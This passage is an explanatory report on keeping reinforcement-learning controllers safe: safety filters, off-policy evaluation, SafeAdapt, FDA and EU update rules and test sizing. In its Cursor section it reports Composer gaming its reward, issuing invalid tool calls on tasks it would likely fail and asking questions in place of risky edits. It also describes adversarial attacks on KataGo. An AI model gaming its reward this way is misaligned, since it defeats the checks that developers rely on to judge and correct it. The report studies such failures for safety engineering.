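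Engineers usually derive the predictions from physics, but Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) learned them from data in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. They first recorded 8,000 steps of a simple controller that was safe but performed poorly. At 50 decisions a second, this would take less than three minutes. They then trained five neural networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states. A plan must keep all five ranges within the limits. The networks continue to learn as new data arrive, and the terminal set grows.

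In four simulated tasks, this filter led to far fewer violations than other safe learning methods, though it earned somewhat less reward. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters wrong by 20%, cut violations by a further factor of about ten and eliminated them on a pendulum task. Balancing a pole on a cart was harder, because the system quickly reached states where the controller could not yet stabilise it.

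The safety argument assumes that the networks' predictions cover what the real system does. Gronauer and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, because the networks are accurate only where they have data. The filter also failed to find a plan on up to 2% of steps in most tasks, and on about 39% in the worst case with a two-jointed arm. After a set number of failures in a row, it replaces the safety limits with penalties and no longer enforces them. Because computing a plan is slow, the researchers used at most 20 units in each hidden layer of the networks.

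### Wrong models and unnecessary interventions

Any filter can fail if its model or its sensors are wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It then needs 12.5 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. Or suppose the road is dry but a faulty sensor puts the obstacle 15 metres away instead of 12. The filter lets the car hold its speed for another half second, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s.

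*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shielding methods make the strong assumption that engineers know how the safety-relevant part of the system behaves. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees nothing once the real system does something that the shield's model rules out. A filter can instead learn its model in operation, but then the filter keeps changing, so verifying it once is not enough.

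Designing for the worst case, which is engineers' usual reply, can make a filter too restrictive to be useful. If the filter is set for braking of 4 m/s², the car can hold its speed only with at least 17.5 metres to spare. If it is set for 1 m/s² to allow for ice, the car needs 55 metres, and in city traffic it would hardly move. A pump filter that always allowed for a burst main during a heatwave might run the largest pump nearly all the time, leaving the learner nothing to optimise.

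Too many interventions can also make a system less safe, because people switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably be enough to get it switched off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started no more than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

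Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening a shield whenever the learner stops making progress. That may be reasonable in a video game, but at a waterworks it would mean accepting a higher risk of low water because electricity costs had stopped falling.

### What a learner picks up behind a filter

A filter also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy proposes holding speed, the filter brakes instead, and the car earns a reward for avoiding the obstacle. If the training algorithm credits that reward to holding speed, the policy learns to rely on the filter. The algorithm can instead penalise the proposed action or record braking as the action taken. Alshiekh and colleagues update the policy on the executed action and discuss either penalising the unsafe proposal or giving it the same reward. In both cases the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so they keep the filter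 on after training.

For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to compare these options. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested each trained policy with the filter on and off. The results below are averages over ten random seeds for the PPO algorithm on the two-dimensional docking task, where the filter enforced speed limits.

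| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps with an intervention, filter on | Steps breaking a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.1 of 710 | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, trained on the executed action | 0% | 0% | 371 of 371 | 18 of 18 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1.0 of 763 | 1.1 of 759 |

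With its filter off, the policy in the first row broke a speed limit on two thirds of its steps, although its docking rates suggest that it could still dock. Training with a small penalty for each intervention almost eliminated the problem, but the penalty was not always so effective. When Hamilton and colleagues switched off a filter that predicted the backup controller's path, the docking rate fell from 92% to 34% for policies trained without a penalty and from 73% to 46% for those trained with one. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did as well without the filter as with it. Whether a policy became dependent on its filter also varied with the random seed.

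*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that removing a filter and its penalty during training made control worse on a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The experiment removed both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

PPO learned almost nothing useful when trained on the executed action, which seems the natural remedy for dependence on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter's interventions prevented the policy from exploring. Another likely reason is that PPO's calculations assume that the policy itself chose the recorded actions. SAC, by contrast, can learn from actions chosen by another controller, and on the pendulum its policies hardly ever triggered the filter and balanced just as well without it. However, SAC failed to learn two-dimensional docking with any of the training methods, so this study's evidence for the remedy comes from the simplest task.

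Frequent interventions can also stop a system from learning altogether. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that when a filter replaces many different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, they all have the same result, so the algorithm cannot learn which was closer to being safe. In one experiment, a simulated cart had to balance a pole at a position up to 20 centimetres from the one the backup controller steered towards. When the two positions differed, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps.

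Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learner's action + λ × backup action

The weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its edge, so the learner still affects the result during most interventions. Blending also reduces the random variation the learner uses to explore, making the system more cautious near the edge. But a blend with a safe action is not always safe. In the car example, an equal mix of holding speed and full braking slows the car at 2.5 m/s², which does not stop it in time. AutoSafe therefore gives the backup controller full control when the monitor detects an imminent violation.

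Cao and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average number of safety violations, and the last column the return on the quadrotor task:

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot | Quadrotor return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 | 0.6 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 | 0.0 |
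| Barrier-function filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 | 132 |
| Simplex filter | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 | 17.5 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 741 |

The Lagrangian method, which has to experience violations before it can correct them, had the most violations on three of the four tasks. The barrier filter reduced but did not eliminate violations on three tasks, and on the four-legged robot it did far worse than no safety method. Adding a filter therefore does not by itself make a system safe. AutoSafe's clearest advantage was on the quadrotor. The Simplex filter earned a slightly higher return than AutoSafe on glucose control, and the two methods' returns on the four-legged robot varied too much to show which was better.

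AutoSafe also learned while controlling a real cart-pole, making 50 decisions a second as a separate computer periodically sent it new weights. Over three runs, its performance improved and it gradually relied less on the backup controller. It did learn in operation, but on a laboratory device that engineers can model well. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model could limit exploration and performance.

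### Unsafe policies behind a safe record

A filter can also hide forgetting. For example, a pump policy that has kept learning through a mild spring may no longer work well on hot evenings. The filter then intervenes more often and keeps the tank above three metres, so the safety record does not show the decline.

No filter catches every unsafe action. Suppose a policy proposes one action a minute and the filter misses one unsafe action in 10,000. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the policy makes about 526 unsafe proposals a year, and the filter misses one roughly every 19 years. If the policy deteriorates until one proposal in ten is unsafe, the filter misses about five a year. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

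Operators can detect this decline by recording how often the filter intervenes and how large its corrections are. A low rate may only mean that the weather has been mild, so they should also run each new version of the policy on the same simulated scenarios with the filter off. A rising rate could trigger a return to earlier weights. SafeAdapt, one of the methods for approving updates, is designed to prevent such forgetting before an update takes effect.

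A monitor can also warn of a likely safety violation without choosing an action. SMARLA, by the research group that developed the STARLA testing method, learns from recorded runs to estimate the probability that the current run will end in a violation. On three standard simulated tasks, it predicted violations accurately with few false alarms, typically about halfway through a run, which could give an operator time to take over. SMARLA needs no model of the system, but its predictions are not guaranteed to be correct. They may also become less accurate when the policy's weights change, because SMARLA learned from an older version's behaviour.

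### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA combined several of these precautions on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to let engineers change how it flies. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, controlled it on 21 test flights, which included mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Engineers revised the agents between flights and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

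The flights show that engineers can revise a learned controller quickly on a real aircraft when something else can take over. But the engineers changed the agents on the ground between flights, so the agents were not learning in operation. The safety pilots never had to step in during the dogfights, so those flights did not test whether they could have done so in time.

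## The case for approving every update before it takes effect

The agents that flew the X-62A changed only between flights, when none of them was in control. A waterworks could update the policy that runs its pumps in the same way. That policy would keep its weights fixed during operation and record what happens. A separate computer would train a new version on those records, and the new version would replace the old one only if it passed a test that engineers wrote beforehand.

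The test works with any training method, whereas the proofs for safe learning algorithms depend on how the policy is trained. It also checks the policy itself, so it can detect forgetting that a safety filter would hide.

It is difficult to test a policy without letting it act. Learning from live data is most useful where the simulator is wrong, which limits the simulator's value for testing the updated policy. Much of the research is therefore on judging the new policy from data recorded under the old one.

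### Judging a new policy from the old one's records

This is off-policy evaluation, and its basic method is *importance sampling*. Suppose that in one situation the old policy runs the large pump 20% of the time and the small pump 80%, while a new policy would run them 60% and 40% of the time. Engineers can estimate the new policy's average reward by counting each record of the large pump three times (0.6/0.2) and each record of the small pump as half a record (0.4/0.8). If the large pump earned an average reward of 10 and the small one 5, then 100 records give an estimate of (20 × 3 × 10 + 80 × 0.5 × 5)/100 = 8. This matches what the new policy would earn on average, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

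For a sequence of T decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. With n recorded sequences, whose returns are G₁ to G_n, the estimate is

estimated return = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_nG_n) / n

The town's demand for water follows the same probabilities whichever policy is in control, so those probabilities cancel out of the formula. Engineers therefore don't need a simulator, and the estimate is correct on average.

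The method requires that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take, because a controller that always makes the same choice in the same situation provides no information about the alternatives. Operators would have to let the live policy choose at random some of the time, which is a form of exploration on the real pumps.

### Why long sequences defeat the method

*Contextual bandits* are problems with a single decision, such as which advertisement to show, so each weight is a single ratio. Even then, *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) warns that the estimate varies a lot when the old policy rarely took the recorded action. For a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 steps is 2²⁰, or about one million.

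Suppose the old policy uses a coin toss every minute to choose between two pumps, and the new one always runs the larger. A 20-minute record gets a weight above zero only if the coin toss selected the larger pump all 20 times, which happens about once in a million. With 1,000 records, the estimate is zero 99.9% of the time, and otherwise it is about 1,000 times too high. These errors would average out over many sets of records, but the waterworks has only one set.

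Small differences between policies also compound over many steps. Suppose the new policy instead chooses the larger pump 55% of the time, so each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9. A common rule of thumb estimates how many records from the new policy would be equally informative by dividing the number of existing records by the average squared weight, which here grows by 1% with every step. After 20 steps, the existing records are only as informative as about 18% fewer records from the new policy. Over the 1,440 decisions in a day, engineers would need about 1.7 million recorded days to learn as much as from one day under the new policy.

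A safety test also has to allow for bad luck in the data. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* uses an inequality from Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, which gives this lower bound on the true return with confidence 1 − δ:

average − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted returns and b is their largest possible value. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and engineers want 95% confidence from 1,000 records. The last term is 0.017 for a single decision with a ratio of at most 2, but about 9,000 for 20 such decisions, which makes the bound useless.

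Engineers can cap the large weights to steady the estimate. If returns are never negative, a cap can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound remains valid. But many good policies then fail the test, because the cap removes most of the evidence in their favour.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh turned such bounds into a test for new policies in 2015. Their method, high-confidence policy improvement, has four steps:

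1. Split the recorded data into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to propose a new policy.
3. Use the test part to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return.
4. Deploy the policy if the bound is above the required level. Otherwise, return "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

The split matters because the policy that training picks looks good on the training records partly by luck. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes one way to propose a new policy. The computer trains a policy, blends it with the old one in proportions from 0% to 100%, and chooses the blend with the highest lower bound. Blends close to the old policy have ratios close to 1, which makes their bounds tighter, so the method tends to favour small changes.

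This can still take a lot of data. Suppose a new pump policy appears to save €3 a day, and the estimated daily saving has a standard deviation of €40. For a large sample of n days, an approximate 95% lower bound on the average daily saving is 3 − 1.645 × 40/√n. If engineers test ten candidate policies, they have to divide the permitted 5% error among the ten tests, which raises the factor from 1.645 to 2.576.

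| Test days | Candidates tested | Lower bound on daily saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | −€0.29 | Keep the old policy |
| 900 | 1 | €0.81 | Deploy the new policy |
| 900 | 10 | −€0.43 | Keep the old policy |

Nine hundred days is about two and a half years, so this waterworks could not approve an update every night. The permitted 5% error also applies to each test separately, so the risk adds up over repeated updates.

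Several later methods change what the new policy has to beat. The method in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) lets the user set a minimum performance and a confidence level. It runs at intervals, and each time the chance that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) uses a bound that covers all the policies under consideration at once, so the computer can use all the data for both training and testing. It keeps collecting data under the old policy until it can guarantee an improvement. But this method, too, is for single decisions.

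In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a new policy replaces the current one when the lower bound on the new policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. This rule allows for error in the new policy's estimate but not in the current one's, so a worse policy can pass if the current policy's performance is underestimated.

All these rules compare returns, and a return can hide a safety problem. In 2019 Thomas and other colleagues published a wider form of the method in the journal *Science*. Users can define their own measure of unwanted behaviour, g, with values above zero counting as unacceptable. The algorithm must then ensure that

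Pr(g(new policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

There can be several such requirements, each with its own δ. In one demonstration, the algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients without making dangerously low blood sugar more common. At the pumping station, g could be the share of days with low water minus the share that the operators will accept. A new policy would then have to meet that limit no matter how much electricity it saved.

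Returning "no solution found" is safe only if the old policy is still safe. If operators discover a fault in the old policy, they need another fallback, such as a simple rule that runs the largest pump.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

An update is riskiest where it changes the policy's behaviour on little evidence. Laroche and colleagues therefore restrict what the computer may propose. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, they count N(s, a), the number of times the records contain action a in situation s, and require that

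π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) whenever N(s, a) < N_min

Suppose the records include 100 visits to one situation. The old policy ran the largest pump 50 times and the smallest 10 times, and left the pumps off 40 times. If N_min is 20, the new policy must keep a 10% chance of running the smallest pump. It may divide the other 90% between running the largest pump and leaving the pumps off.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. Raising the threshold N_min shrinks the permitted shortfall but also leaves less room for improvement. The rule also preserves the old policy's mistakes, so if the smallest pump is a bad choice in that situation, the new policy still has to choose it one time in ten.

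*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict threshold with a budget for change:

sum over actions of e(s, a) × |π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about an action. Suppose ε is 0.05, and e(s, a) is 0.1 for the largest pump, 0.1 for leaving the pumps off, and 0.3 for the smallest pump. The new policy could move 25 percentage points of probability from "off" to the largest pump, but only 12.5 points from "off" to the smallest. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) reports that the soft version has a looser proven limit on the shortfall, but safely found better policies in experiments. Both versions assume that engineers know the old policy's probabilities. If human operators ran the plant, engineers would have to estimate them from the records.

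In a more recent approach called *abstention*, the learner leaves the choice to the old policy where the evidence is unclear. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) compared this approach with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement. With at least 1,000 records, abstention found a better policy more often than either version, and its rate of mistakes was competitive. With 500 records or fewer, choosing the policy with the best estimated value did better.

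Counting works only when situations repeat. The same combination of tank level, measured to the millimetre, demand and time of day may never occur twice. Engineers then need some measure of how similar two situations are, and the guarantee depends on that measure.

### SafeAdapt: certifying a range of weights in advance

The methods above estimate how a new policy will perform. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) instead calculate a range of weights that cannot produce certain unsafe actions, and let the policy learn freely within that range. In effect, they approve every update in the range before training starts.

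For example, the toy pump controller from earlier runs the largest pump when 2 × shortfall + 1 × demand − 5 is above zero. Suppose leaving this pump off is unsafe on a hot evening, when the shortfall is 1 and demand is 4. If the numbers 2, 1 and 5 can each change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible value of the formula that evening is 1.9 + 0.9 × 4 − 5.1 = 0.4, so the pump runs for every combination in that range.

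The update on a mild evening changed the formula to 1.75 × shortfall + 0.5 × demand − 5.25, which left the pump off on hot evenings. SafeAdapt would move each number back to the nearest permitted value, giving 1.9 × shortfall + 0.9 × demand − 5.1. The score on a mild evening still falls, from −1 to −1.4, so the controller still learns from the update. On a hot evening the score is 0.4, so the pump runs.

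For a neural network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Label every pair of a situation and an action as unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe situation at the next step.
2. List the situations that have at least one unsafe action, with the safe actions for each.
3. Find the largest box of weights around the current ones in which the policy always prefers a safe action in those situations.
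4. Train on the new task. After each update, clip any weight outside the box to the nearest edge.

SafeAdapt checks a box with *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could produce. It requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed m/(1 + m), where m is the largest number of safe actions in any listed situation. If m is 2, the total must exceed two thirds, so at least one safe action has a probability above one third and every unsafe action has a probability below one third. The policy's most probable action is therefore safe.

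The box can have different widths in different directions. In the pump example, the largest box would let the shortfall number and the constant each change by almost 0.33, but the demand number by only about 0.08, because demand on a hot evening multiplies any change to that number by four.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games, with ten random seeds for each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. In each game, the new task changes where the holes or poisoned apples are. They compared the method with others including Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which penalises but does not forbid changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task.

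| Game and method | Old task: risky situations handled safely | Old task: runs without an unsafe event | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, no protection | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, no protection | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
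| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt kept the old task safe and did as well on the new task as training without protection. The Poisoned Apple results also show why running a policy is not enough to test it. The policy trained without protection chose unsafe actions in 7% of the risky situations, but it would have passed tests from the usual starting point because the agent never met those situations in any run.

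The guarantee covers only safety on the old task, not reward. In Poisoned Apple, the reward on the old task was 1.96 before the update and fell by more than half with SafeAdapt. The guarantee also does not stop the agent from falling into holes while it learns the new task. It assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action, which rules out random exploration.

The labels cover only one step ahead. At the pumping station, low water may become unavoidable well before it happens, so engineers would also have to label earlier decisions as unsafe, which requires predicting how the tank will respond. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, but that would again require a model.

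The proof also requires a finite list of situations, and the bounds become less useful as networks grow. If a unit's output lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and the next layer subtracts that output from itself, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −1.2 to 1.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the box that SafeAdapt can certify shrinks. On Frozen Lake grids of up to 8 × 8 squares, the agent remained completely safe on the old task, but its performance on the new task fell slightly at the largest size.

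### The FDA's change control plans

American regulators also approve ranges of changes in advance. A company that wants to make a significant change to a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, US law has let companies include a *predetermined change control plan* in their application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. Under the FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The guidance is final but not legally binding.

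In the December 2024 version, the FDA asks companies to set pass marks in advance and to keep test data separate from training and tuning data. Companies should compare each update with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If updates were compared only with the previous version, and each could lose half a percentage point of accuracy, ten updates could lose five points without failing a test.

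In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA staff described an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed the company to speed up detection by retraining the system, provided accuracy stayed above set levels. A retrained version that was 20% faster and equally accurate needed no new application. Changing the dose of the imaging drug did need one, because the plan did not mention it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) also note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission.

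The guidance also says the FDA "will consider" plans for devices to update themselves, anywhere from once a year to continuously. The agency suggests that companies set boundaries on these changes and discuss them with it before applying. Companies should also explain whether every device will change in the same way or adapt to its own hospital or patients. According to StarFish Medical, a device design company, the August 2025 version still covers automatic updates.

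Although adaptive AI devices were allowed in principle, the FDA had authorised none by late 2024, agency official Jessica Paulsen said, according to Healthcare Dive. A continuously learning device would have to run its own tests, because no human could check each version before it took effect.

The imaging software is also much easier to test than a controller. A company can test every new version on the same stored images, because the software's answer does not change the image. But when a new pump policy makes a different choice from the one in the records, the tank levels recorded after that point no longer apply. A company that wanted such a plan for a reinforcement learning controller would therefore have to deal with the problem of off-policy evaluation or convince the FDA that its simulator was accurate.

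### European law and the living safety case

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial change requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. EASA's controlled updates for aircraft differ because developers train each new version offline.

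Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, a pump policy that stops using the smallest pump also stops collecting data about it. If a repair later made that pump more efficient, the policy would have no evidence that it should use it again. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that monitoring after release should help providers deal with risks from continued learning more quickly.

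The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed these requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include AI safety components in water supply, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the supporting standards, on quality management. Providers therefore have little official detail on how precisely they must describe a future change for Article 43(4) to cover it.

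A predetermined plan also leaves open what happens to the safety case. In 2018 John Bragg and Ibrahim Habli proposed that developers of reinforcement learning systems keep the safety case up to date as the system learns, instead of finishing it before release. At the waterworks, each new policy would come with its own test results. Operators would also keep checking the safety case's assumptions, such as the maximum daily demand, and stop approving updates if one no longer held. The safety case would then describe the policy actually running the pumps, but somebody would have to review it at every update.

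### Cursor's five-hour loop

The company Cursor runs a very fast version of this process for Composer, an AI model that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that the model processes, from users' interactions with the current version.
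2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights.
4. Run the new version on a set of coding tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. Release it if the tests show no significant decline.

Each round of training mostly uses data from the version it is about to update, so Cursor largely avoids learning from another policy's records. It measures some effects by giving different versions to different users. In one such comparison for Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains were modest, but they were measured on real users, who are harder to simulate than the computer that runs the code.

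Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It acts on a user's computer by issuing commands known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The share of replies that included edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught this problem, and they then changed the reward. They do not say how they found the broken calls, or how many updates the pre-release tests have rejected.

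These habits developed from live data, so at least some versions that showed them had probably passed the tests. A coding test can miss a broken tool call on a task the model would have failed anyway, because the score is the same. Gradual change is also hard to detect when updates are this frequent. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 updates a week. If each one made edits 0.5% less common, they would all pass a test that allowed a 1% decline from the previous version. By the end of the week, edits would be about 15% less common. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as the FDA recommends, would reveal the decline, but only if the tests measured how often the model edits code.

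Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, where a user can reject a bad edit and try again. At a waterworks, however, operators might discover the problem only when a tank runs empty.

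## Do tests before deployment predict safety in operation?

All four views depend on testing, but in different ways. Engineers who freeze a policy before use need tests to predict how often it will fail in service, because the policy cannot learn from a mistake that the tests missed. Engineers who approve each update need equally accurate predictions quickly for every new version. Poor predictions would weaken the case for both approaches, so evidence that tests predict poorly is not automatically evidence for learning in operation.

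A safety filter reduces what the tests must cover. Predictions about the policy can be wrong as long as the tests of the filter, its sensors and its backup controller are accurate. Researchers who build safety into the learning algorithm need tests mainly to confirm the assumptions of their proofs, for example that the cautious first policy meets the safety limit.

### How much testing a safety target requires

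If a policy completes n independent trials without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A policy that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n, and this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. If one trial fails, the 95% confidence limit rises to about 4.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table adds aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures and a target for the pumping station.

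| Event | Target rate | Testing needed with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |
| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
| Reported road injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About two months for the same cars |
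| Day with low water | 1 in 1,000 days | 3,000 days | About eight years for one station |

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Aviation regulators do not ask for three billion hours of testing. Developers combine tests with backup systems, analysis of how components fail, and a controlled development process. As explained earlier, this approach is harder to apply to a neural policy.

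In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes, and that the accident-free record is the only evidence of safety. Developers may need fewer miles if they have other good evidence, but they can't simply add the miles together if they change the software every month.

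### When accelerated testing helps

Engineers need far less testing if they know which situations can cause failures. Suppose an aircraft's policy can fail catastrophically only in a situation that arises once in a million flight hours. If the policy handles that situation 3,000 times in a simulator without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails there less than once in a thousand times, and therefore less than once in a billion flight hours overall.

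The 3,000 tests are enough only if the other 999,999 hours are also free of catastrophic failures, to the same standard of one in a billion. The tests provide no evidence about those hours, so engineers need another reason to believe they are safe, such as a proof or a verified safety filter. The accelerated tests described earlier depend on a similar assumption, and also on knowing how often dangerous conditions occur in service.

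Simulators can also run faster than real time. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at a thousand times normal speed, would complete three billion flight hours in 125 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft. If the simulator leaves out a fault that would destroy a real aircraft once every 10 million hours on average, the true failure rate is at least 100 times the target, and more simulation will not reveal the fault.

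### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Random tests can miss failures even when the simulator is perfect. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used deep reinforcement learning to train five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing and five to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall. After a little under 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An engineer who ran 10,000 random tests on that agent would have about a 91% chance of seeing no falls. With 300,000 tests, the chance would still be about 1 in 15.

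Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict, from the starting situation, how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often during training. They then drew many starting situations at random and ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

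| | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random tests | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random tests | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

The first two rows are medians over the five agents. In the last two, the aim was to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

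Random testing was also a poor way to choose between policies. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in the random tests, so they could not use those tests to choose among the 36. With the predictor, they could choose a version at least three times as reliable.

All the starting situations were ones the task normally produces, so these failures did not depend on unusual conditions. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as its earlier versions. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate it as very unlikely. A limited number of tests would then probably miss it, and the estimated failure rate would be too low.

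A more dramatic example is KataGo, a Go program that learned by reinforcement learning, mainly from games against itself, and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of their games against it. These opponents exploited a flaw in KataGo's play rather than playing Go well. In the main attack, the opponent lets KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. The same attack beat other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

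KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that the attack produces. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the updated networks and found that newly trained opponents could still beat them. One opponent beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games with a different attack, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more positions before each move.

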